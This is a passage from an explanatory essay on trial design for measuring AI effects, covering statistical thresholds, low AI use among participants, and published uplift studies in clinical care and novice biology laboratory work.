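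The guidelines also recommend that researchers claim a new effect of AI only when the p-value is below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05. This guards against false discoveries, but a trial then needs about 1.7 times as many cases to keep the same 80% chance of detecting an effect. If researchers adopt the stricter threshold without enlarging their trials, they will miss more real effects, which could make unclear null results more common.

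The guidelines' template for stating a result works well for AI Consult. In 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi, giving clinical officers the tool led to an estimated 5 fewer treatment failures within 14 days per 1,000 patients (from 13 fewer to 1 more), compared with the same record system without it, over 12 weeks. Any claim about other clinics, later models or clinicians who follow every alert needs further evidence. The guidelines are new, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

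### Testing what people can do with AI

Participants in a trial of whether AI could help people do something dangerous may barely use the AI, while a real wrongdoer might use it heavily.

Suppose an AI raises a determined user's chance of completing a difficult task from 10% to 30%, but only a quarter of the participants with access use it seriously, and the rest gain nothing. The success rate is then 15% with access and 10% without. A trial with 75 people per group that found exactly this difference would report a gain of 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −6 to 16. Even the top of that interval is below the 20-point gain for determined users, because the interval accounts for chance but not for participants who barely used the tool.

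Dividing the measured effect by the share of serious users would give the right answer in this example. In practice, people who choose to use an AI seriously may gain more or less from it than others would. Someone with a strong motive might also practise for months, so the effect among compliers in a trial of students isn't an upper limit on what that person could gain.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the 77 people who had language models and the internet, 4 (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) who had the internet alone.

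Use of the models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (short pieces of text) per person, and 40% of the group never uploaded an image for the models to examine. The per-protocol analysis didn't account for these differences. To be included, participants had to attend at least 35 of the 39 sessions or finish every task, and they also had to interact with the study's resources at least once. A web search or a training session met that last requirement, so the analysis could include people who never asked a model a question.

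Still, low use probably isn't the main reason for the null result. Participants with the models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and heavier users weren't significantly more successful at growing cells, the only task where the researchers could make this comparison. The comparison is weak evidence, because people who are struggling may ask for more help. A bigger problem was that the whole trial had only nine successes. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them.

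Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6. The top of that range is a plausible upper limit for novices who use mid-2025 models as the participants did. The researchers caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

Novices gained much more on computer-based biology tasks in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). Access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an odds ratio of 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87). A good answer from the model can complete most of such a task, whereas in a laboratory someone still has to carry it out by hand. The two studies also had different participants and tasks, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the manual work.

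#### Getting participants to use the AI

Making a tool available often doesn't get people to use it. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), 13 instructors, about half of those who gave feedback, described uneven or unexpectedly low use, or a difference between optional and required use. One said that students ignored the tools unless they earned bonus points for using them or the course required it. Another found that students used the course's practice exam tool extensively but did the weekly assignments with their own AI, so low use of the assigned tool doesn't always mean low use of AI.

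People can also use an AI more as a trial goes on, as customer-service agents did in *Generative AI in Action*. A test that lasts an afternoon may end before participants have learned what the AI is good for.

Most of these trials are also small. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers about trials of human performance with language models. The median trial they discussed had 110 participants. With 55 people in each group and a success rate of around 50%, it can reliably detect only differences of about 27 percentage points or more. If access raises the share of participants who use the AI by 70 points, the AI would have to raise users' success rate by about 38 points for the trial to reliably detect the effect.

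The researchers also said that results are hard to interpret because models change and users become more skilled. A company that used a null result from 2025 to judge a current model would be assuming that neither the models nor users' skill had improved since then.

Researchers who want to know what people could do with an AI should test a group that has to use it and has had time to practise. A second group with optional access would show what happens when people decide for themselves whether to use it, and a third without AI would provide the comparison for both. If the group that had to use the AI did much better than the group that could choose, a null result for optional access would be weak evidence about the danger from a determined user.
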